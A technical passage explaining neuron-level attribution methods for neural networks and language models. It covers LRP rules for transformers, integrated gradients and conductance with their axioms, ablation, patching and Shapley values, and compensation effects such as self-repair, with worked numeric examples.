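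The LRP factor can be far larger than the slope of an activation function that does not pass through the origin. A sigmoid has a value of about 0.5 when its input is 0.01, so the factor is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful scores for networks with sigmoids or softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that is positive at zero. The Rescale factor does not have this problem, because it is always the average slope between two states.

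### Freezing parts of a transformer

Transformers contain operations that the simple layer rules do not cover. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) showed that gradient times input violates conservation in two of these operations.

One problem is normalisation, where almost all the relevance is lost, for the reason given in the previous section. The other is attention. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors from different tokens, and the weights also depend on those tokens. The gradient therefore counts a token's effect on the weights as well as what the token supplies to the average. The total can be too large or too small, so some heads get too much credit in the explanation and others too little.

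To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the normalisation denominator as constants in the backward pass. Each operation is then linear, and LRP reduces to gradient times input on the modified network. A programmer only has to mark these terms so that no gradient flows through them. The forward pass stays the same.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines these rules with two others for use inside language models. SiLU, also called Swish, equals its input z times a gating factor σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid. GELU has the same form with a slightly different factor.

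| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Hold the denominator constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| SiLU or GELU | Hold the gating factor constant |
| Product of two branches | Halve the gradient |

Holding the gating factor constant replaces the slope with f(z) / z, which is the LRP factor again. Dividing by z is safe here because SiLU and GELU pass through the origin. This factor can also be more accurate than the slope for large changes. Near z = −1.28, SiLU reaches its lowest point, about −0.28, and its slope is zero. If one child supplies the whole input, gradient times activation gives that child zero, while the constant factor gives it about −0.28, which is exactly the difference between the present activation and the activation at z = 0.

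Treating a ReLU, or the clipped function in case C, in the same way keeps the ratio of output to input constant. The children then score 4 and 1 in case A, 0 and 0 in case B, and 0.5 and 0.5 in case C.

The halving corrects the double counting described earlier for gated neurons. For a product of 3 and 2, it assigns a contribution of 3 to each factor, while the plain gradient assigns 6 to each.

Shrikumar and colleagues had already included a rule for products in the 2016 version of DeepLIFT. It gives the first factor a multiplier equal to the second factor's reference value plus half its change, and vice versa. For factors of 3 and 2 with a reference of zero, this also gives contributions of 3 and 3. If both reference values are 1 instead, the factors change by 2 and 1, and the product rises by 5. The DeepLIFT rule gives 3 and 2, which add up to 5, while halving the gradient and multiplying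 by the changes gives 2 and 1.5, which add up to 3.5. Halving the gradient therefore preserves the total when the reference is zero, but not in general. Without any rule for products, DeepLIFT also double counts, and Ancona and colleagues report that it failed on recurrent networks with gates.

RelP uses the formula for attribution patching but replaces the ordinary gradient with a coefficient from the modified backward pass. It multiplies this coefficient by the difference between a component's activations on two inputs. RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that its scores agreed better with activation patching. The completeness argument no longer applies with two inputs, both because of the half rule and because the frozen terms usually differ between the inputs.

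### From child to parent to output

Arora and colleagues applied these rules to individual MLP neurons and to the edges between them. With a zero baseline, their score for the edge from a child s to a parent t is

edge score = vₛ × ∂vₜ / ∂vₛ

where vₛ and vₜ are the two activations and the gradient comes from the modified backward pass. They compared a version that measures the total effect with one that blocks gradients through the MLPs in between and so measures the direct effect. The direct version selected edges that better preserved the model's behaviour.

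For a gated neuron without biases, the direct edge score has a simple interpretation. Let g be the gate value before SiLU and u the linear value, so that the parent's activation is σ(g) × g × u. If the child supplies p of the gate value and q of the linear value, then

edge score = vₜ × ½ (p / g + q / u)

The child's share of the parent's activation is the average of its shares in the two branches. Suppose g = 2 and u = 3, so the parent's activation is about 5.28, and the child supplies p = 0.5 of g and q = 1 of u. Its shares are a quarter and a third, so its edge score is about 1.54. Removing the child would lower the parent's activation by about 2.83, so here too the halved score differs from the effect of removal.

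An edge score is in units of the parent's activation, so it does not show whether the parent matters for the model's answer. Arora and colleagues therefore convert it into an attribution flow:

flow = (edge score / vₜ) × Rₜ

Here Rₜ is the parent's own score for the output, equal to vₜ times the gradient of an output measure m with respect to vₜ. In their study of state capitals, m is the sum of the model's five highest logits, its raw scores for possible next tokens. The ratio is the fraction of the parent's activation that comes from the child. Multiplying it by Rₜ gives the amount of the output that passes along this edge. The parent's activation cancels, which leaves

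flow = vₛ × ∂vₜ / ∂vₛ × ∂m / ∂vₜ

Flow also shows whether a child raises or lowers the output, even when the sign of its edge score is misleading. Suppose a parent has an activation of −2 and a score of 6 for the output, so its negative activation raises the output. A child with an edge score of −0.5 supplies a quarter of the parent's activation, so its flow is 1.5. It therefore helps to raise the output, although its negative edge score makes it appear to inhibit the parent. If the edge scores of all the parent's children add up to its activation, their flows add up to its score for the output.

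A researcher who wants to know what makes a neuron fire needs the edge score. Flow is more useful in a graph meant to explain an answer, because it gives a small weight to a large contribution if the parent hardly affects the answer. A small flow is therefore not evidence that the child contributes little to the parent.

Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention and normalisation in the same way in their circuit tracing, which uses learned features, the sparser units mentioned earlier. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) also notes that the LRP rules match the way Elhage and colleagues make transformers linear. Arora and colleagues need the further rules for SiLU and products because they keep the original neurons and measure contributions to activations, not pre-activations.

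### What freezing assumes

Freezing a term treats its value as given, so the resulting scores are incomplete if any child contributed to that value, which is often the case.

The assumption is clearest in attention. Each head compares a query from the token that receives information with keys from the tokens that might supply it. Suppose a head gives an earlier token a weight of 0.9, and that token's vector would add 10 to the parent at full weight, so the head supplies 9. A child at the later token shapes the query. Without this child, the weight would fall to 0.1 and the head would supply 1. The child is responsible for a difference of 8, but its frozen score through this head is zero. Ali and colleagues state that the query side receives no relevance when the attention weights are held constant. A child that affects the keys also gets no credit for that effect, though it keeps the credit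 for any content it supplies.

Case B shows the same assumption applied to a single neuron. Child c closes the parent's gate, and freezing the closed gate gives c a score of zero. With SiLU, a child usually loses only some of its credit, because it still gets credit for its part of z but none for changing the factor σ(z) that multiplies z.

Frozen scores are therefore suited to finding which children supplied the parent's activation, given where the heads attended and which gates were open, but not to finding why a head attended to a certain token. To study that, a researcher can make the attention score itself the parent. Chen and colleagues showed that this score is a sum over earlier components when the query is held fixed. Holding the key fixed instead makes it a sum over the children that shape the query.

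## Adding up gradients along a path: integrated gradients and conductance

Gradient times activation uses the gradient at a single point, and DeepLIFT replaces that gradient with a ratio between two points. Integrated gradients keeps the gradient but averages it over many states between the baseline and the current one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to score a network's inputs, such as pixels, by their contribution to its output. The same formula works inside a network, with a hidden parent as the output and a layer of children as the inputs.

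### The formula

Let xᵢ be the activation of child i and xᵢ′ its baseline value. A number α runs from 0 to 1 and moves all the children together along a straight line, so that child i has the value xᵢ′ + α(xᵢ − xᵢ′). If y is the parent's activation, then

score of child i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

Since α covers a range of length 1, the integral is the average gradient along the line. The scores are complete because each tiny step along the line changes the parent by the sum, over the children, of gradient times change in activation. Adding up a child's terms over all the steps gives its score, so the scores sum to the parent's whole change.

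A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

score of child i ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σ ∂y/∂xᵢ at α = k/m, for k = 1, 2, …, m

With m = 1 and a zero baseline, this is gradient times activation. Each further point requires one forward and one backward pass, which together give the gradients for all the children. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking whether the scores add up to the change in the output, and using more steps if the scores don't.

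### The three cases

In case A, the children rise together from zero to a = 2 and b = 1, so the parent's pre-activation is 5α − 3. The ReLU is active only after α = 0.6, which is the last 0.4 of the path. The gradient with respect to a is 0 before that point and 2 after it, so its average over the path is 0.8. Multiplying this average by a's activation gives a score of 1.6. The same calculation gives 0.4 for b, and the two scores add up to the parent's activation of 2. Gradient times activation gives 4 and 1 because it uses the gradient at the end of the path for the whole path.

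Four steps would be too few here. Two of the four points lie beyond 0.6, so the sum treats the ReLU as active for half the path and gives 2 and 0.5, a total of 2.5. When a path crosses a single threshold, a sum with m steps can misplace that threshold by at most 1/m of the path. The path can cross many thresholds when the parent is several layers above its children.

In case C, the children's sum reaches the ceiling of 1 halfway along the path. Each child has a gradient of 1 before that and 0 after it, so each gets 0.5.

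DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores, and the two methods always agree for a parent that reads its children directly through a single pre-activation z. Here z also moves in a straight line, so the average slope of the nonlinear function along the path is the parent's total change divided by the change in z, which is the Rescale multiplier. For such a parent, the two endpoints are enough to calculate the integral exactly.

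Case B again gives 0 and 0. The pre-activation is −2α, so the parent is inactive along the whole path and every gradient is zero. The inhibition would show only in states where a is active and c is not, and the straight path includes no such states. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule detects the inhibition because one of its two orders raises a before c.

A small change in c can also have a large effect on the scores. If c's activation were just below 4/3, the parent would be barely active along the whole line, and the scores would be close to 4 and −4. If it were just above 4/3, both scores would be zero, although the parent's activation would hardly have changed. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that in networks with ReLUs there may be no limit on how fast the scores change with the input. Such a limit exists if the gradient changes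 smoothly.

The scores also depend on how biases are treated. In case A, the bias of −3 stayed fixed while the children's activations rose. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) treats biases as weights on an extra unit, which starts at zero like every other child. The pre-activation in case A is then 2α, the ReLU is active along the whole path, and the scores are 4 for a, 1 for b and −3 for the bias. They still add up to 2, but the children's scores are now the same as under gradient times activation. For ReLUs, the paper can therefore replace the integral with the gradient at the endpoint. It does the same for GELU as an approximation.

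Integrated gradients handles a product of two branches without a special rule. Along the straight line from the baseline to the present values, the average gradient with respect to one factor is the midpoint between the other factor's baseline and present values. DeepLIFT's rule for products uses the same multiplier. The two factors' contributions then add up to the change in the product for any baseline, which halving the gradient does not guarantee, but integrated gradients takes several backward passes instead of one.

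### Conductance

So far the line has run through the children's activations. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) instead draws the line through the network's inputs and lets the hidden neurons' activations change as they normally would. The paper calls the resulting score conductance. It takes the network's output as the parent, but the derivation is the same for a hidden parent.

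Let eᵢ be the value of input i, such as the brightness of a pixel, and eᵢ′ its baseline value. The integrated-gradients score of this input for the parent is (eᵢ − eᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂eᵢ dα. If all of the input's influence on the parent passes through one layer of children, the chain rule splits the gradient into one term per child:

∂y/∂eᵢ = Σⱼ ∂y/∂xⱼ × ∂xⱼ/∂eᵢ

Keeping only the term for child j gives the part of the input's score that flows through that child. Adding up these parts over all the inputs gives

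conductance of child j = Σᵢ (eᵢ − eᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xⱼ × ∂xⱼ/∂eᵢ dα

Every term belongs to exactly one child, so the conductances of the layer add up to the parent's change.

In this form, the calculation needs the gradient of every child with respect to every input at every step. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images because their implementation did not scale well. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that most of this computation is unnecessary.

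Their argument starts from the fact that input i changes along the line at the constant rate eᵢ − eᵢ′. Multiplying this rate by ∂xⱼ/∂eᵢ gives the speed at which that input moves child j. The sum over all the inputs is the child's total speed, dxⱼ/dα. Therefore

conductance of child j = ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xⱼ × dxⱼ/dα dα

The individual inputs have disappeared from the formula. What remains is integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along whatever path the children take while the inputs move in a straight line. The sum for m steps is

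conductance of child j ≈ Σ (∂y/∂xⱼ at step k) × (xⱼ at step k − xⱼ at step k − 1), for k = 1, 2, …, m

Each step needs a forward pass to compute the child's activation and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, as with ordinary integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients is still slower than a method with one backward pass. On ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues measured 293 milliseconds per image for integrated gradients with 10 steps and 93 milliseconds for a version of activation times gradient. On Gemma-3n, a language model, an input of 128 tokens took about 8 seconds with integrated gradients and 0.7 seconds with the other method.

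The children must also form a complete layer for their conductances to add up. The neurons of one MLP in a transformer do not form a complete layer, because the residual stream carries information past them. Melander and colleagues point out that scores for a single MLP or attention block are incomplete for this reason.

### Splitting a score into routes

The chain rule can split the score further. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, multiply the gradients along one route through the network, from an input to the output, and integrate the product as the input moves from its baseline. Adding up all the routes through one neuron gives its conductance. Adding up those that pass along one edge, from child s to parent t, gives the edge's contribution to the output m:

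edge contribution = ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂vₜ × ∂vₜ/∂vₛ × (dvₛ/dα) dα

Here vₛ and vₜ are the activations of the child and the parent, and ∂vₜ/∂vₛ covers only the direct connection between them. The formula is a path-averaged counterpart of the attribution flow that Arora and colleagues calculate from one backward pass. It measures what the edge adds to the output, and leaving out ∂m/∂vₜ gives what the edge adds to the parent.

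A neuron's total contribution can be small because large positive and negative effects cancel. Liu and colleagues studied a neuron in the first hidden layer of a digit classifier that was often active on images of the digit 3 but contributed very little to the network's score for 3. They split its contribution into 16,384 routes through the next two layers and found strong positive and negative routes that almost cancelled. In case B there is nothing to split, because the gradient is zero at every point on the straight line.

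The same experiment shows that the check recommended by Sundararajan and colleagues has a weakness, because the total can be accurate while the score of a particular child is wrong. With 8 steps, the scores of all the routes in the network added up to within 1% of the change in the output. Yet on 179 of 1,012 images, every route through the chosen neuron scored exactly zero, compared with 38 images at 16 steps. The 8-step sum presumably skipped the short stretch of the path where the neuron mattered. With 64 steps, the strongest routes on most images largely matched those found with 512. It is therefore safer to compare the child's score at two step counts.

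### A bent path or a straight one

Conductance and integrated gradients on the hidden layer can give different scores even when the parent, children and baseline are the same. Suppose the children in case B depend on a single input e, which rises from 0 to 4. Child a equals e until e reaches 2, then stays at 2. Child c is ReLU(e − 2), so it starts to rise only when a has stopped. At e = 4 both are 2, as case B requires.

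The path in the hidden layer now has a corner. The parent first rises from 0 to 4 as a becomes active, and then c brings it back to 0. The conductances are 4 for a and −4 for c, so the method finds the inhibition. If the earlier layers made c rise first, both conductances would be zero. Conductance thus depends on how the earlier layers produce the children, and it finds the inhibition in case B partly because a happens to rise first.

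The straight path in the hidden layer does not depend on the earlier layers, but it can pass through states that the network never enters. Halfway along, a and c are both 1. No value of e produces that combination, because c is still zero when e brings a to 1. A gradient there describes how the parent would respond to a state that no input can cause. With conductance, every hidden state on the path is produced by some input.

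An input partway along the path may be strange, such as a photograph at a tenth of its brightness. Liu and colleagues argue that integrated gradients has an advantage over patching because it adds up many small changes, whereas one large replacement can push the network outside its normal operating range. Smaller steps make each change smaller, but they do not make the points along the path more typical of the data.

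Conductance can also be nonzero for a child that is inactive at both the baseline and the input, because the child's activation can rise and fall even along a straight path between them. Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, and the parent's gradient with respect to it is 1 on the way up and 0 on the way down. The child's conductance is then 1, although setting the child to zero on the input would change nothing. This score describes the child's part in the transition from the baseline, which is not always what a researcher means by its contribution on the input.

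Most recent work on circuits uses neither conductance nor a fully equivalent formula. Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but they note that recent benchmarks have adopted two other versions:

- **IG-inputs** averages the gradient while the network's input moves and then multiplies by the child's total change. It matches conductance if the child changes at a steady rate.
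- **IG-activations** moves the child's own activation between its two values. Arora and colleagues use it in their main experiments, with 10 backward passes.

If IG-activations moves one child while the others keep their present values, it gives exactly the effect of removing that child, because the gradients along the line add up to the parent's change when only that child moves. If it moves the whole layer together, it follows the straight path described above. The example with the single input e shows how far the versions can differ:

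| Version | a | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer moves in a straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| IG-inputs | 3.3 | −5 | −1.7 |
| One child moves at a time | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The parent's activation is zero at both ends of the path, so complete attributions must sum to zero, and only those in the first two rows do. IG-inputs is incomplete here because it applies a gradient averaged over the whole path to a child whose activation changes during only half of it.

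### The case from axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find a conclusive test. If a score looks wrong, the fault may lie with the scoring method, with the model, or with the unnatural inputs used to test them, and every experiment they considered mixed these up. They therefore asked which properties any reasonable method should have. The four that matter most here, restated for a parent and its children, are:

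- **Implementation invariance.** If two networks compute the same function from the children to the parent, the children get the same scores in both.
- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the parent's change from its baseline value.
- **Linearity.** If the parent is a weighted sum of two functions, each child's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for those functions.
- **Sensitivity.** A child that the parent does not depend on gets a score of zero.

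DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example that, for children that are never negative, comes down to two ways of building the same parent:

ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂)

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the parent's activation is 1 in both networks. The Rescale rule gives x₁ and x₂ contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second, because the extra ReLU splits the calculation into two stages. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks.

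This is an advantage when measuring a child's total effect, but it cannot apply to a direct effect, which depends on what lies between the two neurons. x₁ reaches the parent directly in the first network but only through another neuron in the second.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy all four axioms, relying on a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project. A path method integrates gradients along some path from the baseline to the present state, and integrated gradients uses a straight line. To choose among the paths, they also required symmetry, which means that two children with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal scores. They proved that the straight line is the only path that guarantees this.

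The proof compares only single paths. Shapley values, which average over every order in which the children could change, also satisfy all of these axioms. When a network computes the smaller of two numbers, integrated gradients attributes the whole result to the smaller one, as the Rescale rule does, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They argue for the straight line on practical grounds, because even one order requires running the network once for every input and passes through unusual mixtures of input and baseline. The axioms therefore do not determine which method to use in case B, where Shapley values show the inhibition and integrated gradients along the straight line does not.

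*Interpretability*, a 2024 post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a further axiom that would settle the choice. A layer's activations form a vector, and the axes can be rotated so that this vector lies along just one of them. The axiom requires that axis to get the whole score and the others to get nothing, because the vector has no component along them.

Two children whose activations, a and b, both end at 1 show why this favours the straight line. We can rotate the axes so that one measures a + b and the other a − b. The difference a − b is zero at the baseline and at the end. A path that raises a before b makes the difference positive for a while, so the difference can receive a score. On the straight line it is always zero, so it receives none. According to Apollo Research's proof sketch, every other path on which no child's activation reverses direction gives a positive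 score to some inactive direction for a suitable function. Averaging several such paths cannot remove the score, since none of them gives a negative score to cancel it.

How much this axiom matters depends on what the axes represent. Apollo Research argues that hidden layers have no obviously preferred coordinates. This is plausible for the residual stream but much less so for MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Arora and colleagues regard individual neurons as a preferred set of axes for this reason. Someone who wants to know how one neuron contributes to another has already chosen the coordinates and may not need the scores to behave well under rotation.

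The argument that the four axioms lead to path methods also has a gap. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that Friedman's theorem covers costs that never fall when demand rises and shares that are never negative, whereas a neuron's activation can fall when a child's rises, and scores can be negative. Their counterexample has a parent equal to x₁ × x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and a present state of (1, 0). The path raises x₂ to 1, raises x₁ to 1, then lowers x₂ back to 0. It gives scores of 1 and −1, although the parent is zero at both ends and never decreases when either child increases. This path satisfies the four axioms, but no average of paths in which no child reverses direction could produce a negative score here.

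They repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no child may get a negative score if the parent never falls as the children move from their baseline values to their present ones. They prove that only averages over paths without reversals satisfy all five axioms, for smooth functions and, under a technical condition, for networks with ReLUs. Their paper leaves open whether any method outside the path family satisfies the original four. Apollo Research cites Friedman's theorem for the first step of its argument, so that argument needs the extra axiom too.

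The added axiom, non-decreasing positivity, counts against conductance. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the children's path can reverse under conductance, as it does for the child that rises and falls, and that such a path can violate the axiom. They take this as a sign that paths with reversals are useful, not as a reason to reject conductance. The axioms support the straight path through the hidden layer more strongly than conductance, although only conductance stays within hidden states the network can produce. The axioms also don't determine the baseline, and the argument depends on completeness, which some readers of Apollo Research's post reject.

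## Removing or replacing the child: ablation and patching

The axioms in the previous section are rules for dividing up a total, and a reader who rejects them has no reason to accept the resulting scores. Removing the child doesn't require dividing a total. If the child contributed to its parent's activation, that activation would have been different without it, and a researcher can test this by removing the child and running the network again.

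Neural networks suit ablation and patching unusually well. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that the usual difficulties of causal analysis are almost reversed in networks, because researchers know every parameter of the causal model, can intervene as often as they like and can read every variable at once. On this view, a gradient score is a prediction of an experiment's result, and where the two disagree, the experimental result takes precedence.

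Ablation also gives stronger evidence than finding that a neuron carries some piece of information. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) surveys ways of studying single neurons in language models, some of which train a classifier to read a concept, such as a part of speech, from the activations. The classifier can succeed even if the network never uses the information, whereas ablation tests whether the neuron affects what the model does.

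### Forcing a value on the child

Let x be the child's activation on an input, y the parent's activation and x′ a replacement value for the child. Researchers in causal inference write do(x = x′) for forcing a variable to take a value, whatever would normally determine it. Then

removal effect of the child = y − y(do(x = x′))

The definition contains no gradient and does not assume linearity. In an ablation, x′ is often zero or the child's average activation. In activation patching, it is the child's activation on a second, chosen input. The choice of x′ can change the measured contribution a great deal, which the next section covers.

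*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains patching with an example. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. To measure a contribution to a hidden parent, the researcher does the same but reads the parent's activation instead of the model's answer.

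The modified run recomputes the activations of all the neurons after the child, so the result is the child's total effect on the parent. Holding the neurons between the child and the parent at their original values gives the direct effect.

A parent that reads its children directly does not even require a second run. If z is its pre-activation, w the child's weight and f the nonlinear function, then

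removal effect = f(z) − f(z − w × (x − x′))

For such a parent, one subtraction and one evaluation of f give the exact effect, so there is little reason to approximate it with a gradient.

In case A, removing a lowers the parent's activation from 2 to 0, an effect of 2, and removing b lowers it from 2 to 1, an effect of 1. These effects sum to 3, although removing both children can lower the activation by at most 2. One unit of the activation depends on both children, so removing either child eliminates that unit, and the sum counts it twice.

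In case B, removing a leaves the parent at 0, an effect of 0. Removing c raises the parent to 4, an effect of −4. Ablation therefore detects and measures the inhibition that gradient times activation, Rescale and integrated gradients all fail to detect. Replacing c's activation with a value of 1 from the second input, instead of 0, would raise the parent only to 1, so patching would give an effect of −1.

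In case C, both effects are 0, although removing the two children together lowers the parent by 1.

### Averaging over orders: Shapley values

When a child's effect depends on which other children are present, one can remove the children one at a time and credit each with the resulting drop in the parent. The credits always sum to the parent's total change, but the individual credits depend on the order of removal. In case A, removing a first credits a with 2 and b with 0, while removing b first credits each with 1. The Shapley value of a child is its average credit over all possible orders, which is 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b.

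In case B, the Shapley values equal the RevealCancel scores, 2 for a and −2 for c, because each of RevealCancel's two groups contains just one child. In case C, whichever child goes second gets all the credit of 1, so each averages 0.5.

With n children, one can group the orders by the set S of children still present alongside child i. Let y(S) be the parent's activation when only the children in S keep their activations. The formula is

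Shapley value of i = (1/n) × Σ [y(S and i) − y(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, |S| is the number of children in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size.

*Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (Li and Cui, 2019) gives the example of a ReLU parent with three children. The children add −1, 4 and −3 to the pre-activation and the bias adds −1, so the total is −1 and the parent outputs zero. Each child's Shapley value is its average effect on the parent's output over the six orders in which the children can be added. The values are −1/6, 4/3 and −7/6. They sum to zero because the parent outputs zero both with all three children and with none. No single value is zero, because the second child alone, or the first two together, would have activated the parent.

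Li and Cui also derive an approximation that avoids going through the orders:

Shapley value of i ≈ Φ((μ + k) / σ) × (wᵢxᵢ + k / n)

Here k is the bias, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the weighted input from a random selection of the children. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the first factor estimates how often such a selection would activate the parent. Each child's score is its weighted input plus an equal share of the bias, multiplied by that factor. For case B the formula gives about 1.5 and −2.2, close to the exact 2 and −2. It does badly in case A, where it gives b a score of −0.2. A normal distribution describes a sum of many terms much better than a sum of two.

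Li and Cui overstate the case when they call the Shapley value the only correct answer in theory. If each child is treated as either present or absent, the Shapley value is the only way to divide the total that gives zero to a child that never matters, treats interchangeable children equally, and adds the shares when two measures are added. This result doesn't apply to integrated gradients, which also uses the values in between, or to ablation, which doesn't divide a total.

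### Shapley values for real neurons

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the idea to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, each the set of weights that a channel's neurons share. They scored each filter by its contribution to accuracy, and removed filters by fixing their outputs at the average. The method needs only the value of the quantity of interest, not how it is computed, so it could use a hidden parent's activation instead of accuracy.

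An exact calculation would need an exponential number of runs, so they sampled random removal orders. In each order, they stopped removing filters once accuracy had fallen below a threshold, since further removals could lower it only slightly. They also kept sampling only the filters whose place in the top 100 was still in doubt. Each shortcut reduced computation by roughly a factor of ten.

Ghorbani and Zou found that removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters left accuracy unchanged. They had to remove about twice as many filters to bring accuracy down to chance when they ranked filters by conductance instead. This comparison favours Shapley values somewhat, because the test removes filters and Shapley values, unlike conductance, average the effects of removing them.

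Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, use the same approach, which they call multiperturbation Shapley-value analysis. In small networks that classify handwritten digits, they compared each neuron's Shapley value with the average size of its incoming and outgoing weights. The two were almost uncorrelated in networks that had about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, and were trained without a penalty on large weights. They were highly correlated when training included such a penalty. The size of a neuron's weights therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing it.

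### Redundant children

Case C illustrates a long-standing objection to ablation. A researcher who removes one child at a time and keeps only those with large effects would discard both children, even though together they account for everything the parent does.

How often other neurons make up for a removed one depends on the network. Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 highest-scoring neurons from digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons. Accuracy fell to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to about 50% in networks trained without it, where the remaining neurons could partly compensate. They found redundancy in a large language model too. Mixtral 8x7B has 256 experts, each an MLP that the model uses for only some tokens. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by only 14%, about as much as removing a single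 top expert.

A defender of ablation can answer that the zeros in case C are correct, because removing a alone would change nothing. The mistake is to conclude that a is not involved, when its zero shows only that it is not needed. Removing both children together corrects this mistake.

Finding the right group to remove is hard. With 20 children there are about a million possible groups, and Sajjad and colleagues note the general problem is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known. Researchers have used shortcuts, such as grouping neurons with similar activations before ablating them, but any shortcut can miss a group.

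Shapley values do better, since each child in case C gets 0.5. But they split the credit among redundant children, so each share can be small. If ten children each had an activation of 1 and any one of them could bring the parent to its ceiling, each would get 0.1. A ranking by Shapley value would put all ten below an unrelated child with a value of 0.2.

### Later layers that compensate

In case C the second child is active all along. A network can also contain a neuron that does little until another neuron fails.

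McGrath and colleagues studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its outputs on 15 other prompts, then measured how much every later layer added directly to the score of the model's preferred answer. After they disabled an important layer, a later attention layer often added more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, the random disabling of units during training that earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

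Two small models show how compensation misleads. Suppose a child x has an activation of 3 and passes it on to a parent y.

- With **self-repair**, a backup neuron stays at zero while x is working and supplies 3 if x fails. The parent is at 3 with or without x.
- With **erasure**, a later neuron subtracts whatever x adds. The parent is at 0 with or without x.

Ablating x has an effect of zero in both models. In the first, however, x supplied the parent's entire activation, and the backup neuron did nothing on the actual input. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the component that acted or to the ones that would have compensated for its removal. They suggest that theories of actual causality, which try to determine what caused a particular event, may help. Such cases are the most serious difficulty for the interventionist view, because a neuron can contribute even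 when removing it would have made no difference.

One reply is that compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still measures part of the effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested this on ordinary text by removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in what the head itself adds to that score. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

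Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though it was generally incomplete. The amount varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work. For some heads, no clear relation appeared between what the head had added and what its removal changed. On some tokens, the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the compensation involves no backup component. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, removing a head usually shrinks the normalisation factor, which enlarges everything else in the stream. Rushing and Nanda write the result as

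change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × change in the head's own part

where S is the factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it. Suppose the score is 10, the head adds 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. They estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

Both studies removed attention layers or heads and measured the model's output. If the parent is instead a hidden neuron soon after the child, fewer layers can compensate for the removal. Holding every neuron in between at its original value prevents backup neurons and erasing neurons from reacting, and the effect of removing x is then 3 in both small models. This answers the objection for direct effects, but it no longer measures what would actually have happened without the child.

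### Patching a direction instead of a neuron

Compensation hides real contributions. Patching can also do the reverse and create an effect that the network does not normally produce.

Many researchers patch directions instead of neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and patching it changes a layer's activations only along that combination. Makelov and colleagues show what can go wrong with a network that computes nothing but y = x. It has three hidden neurons:

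| Hidden neuron | Activation | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 |
| h₃ | x | 1 |

Only h₃ carries the signal to the output. Neuron h₁ follows the input but has no connection to the output, and h₂ has a connection but its activation is zero on every input.

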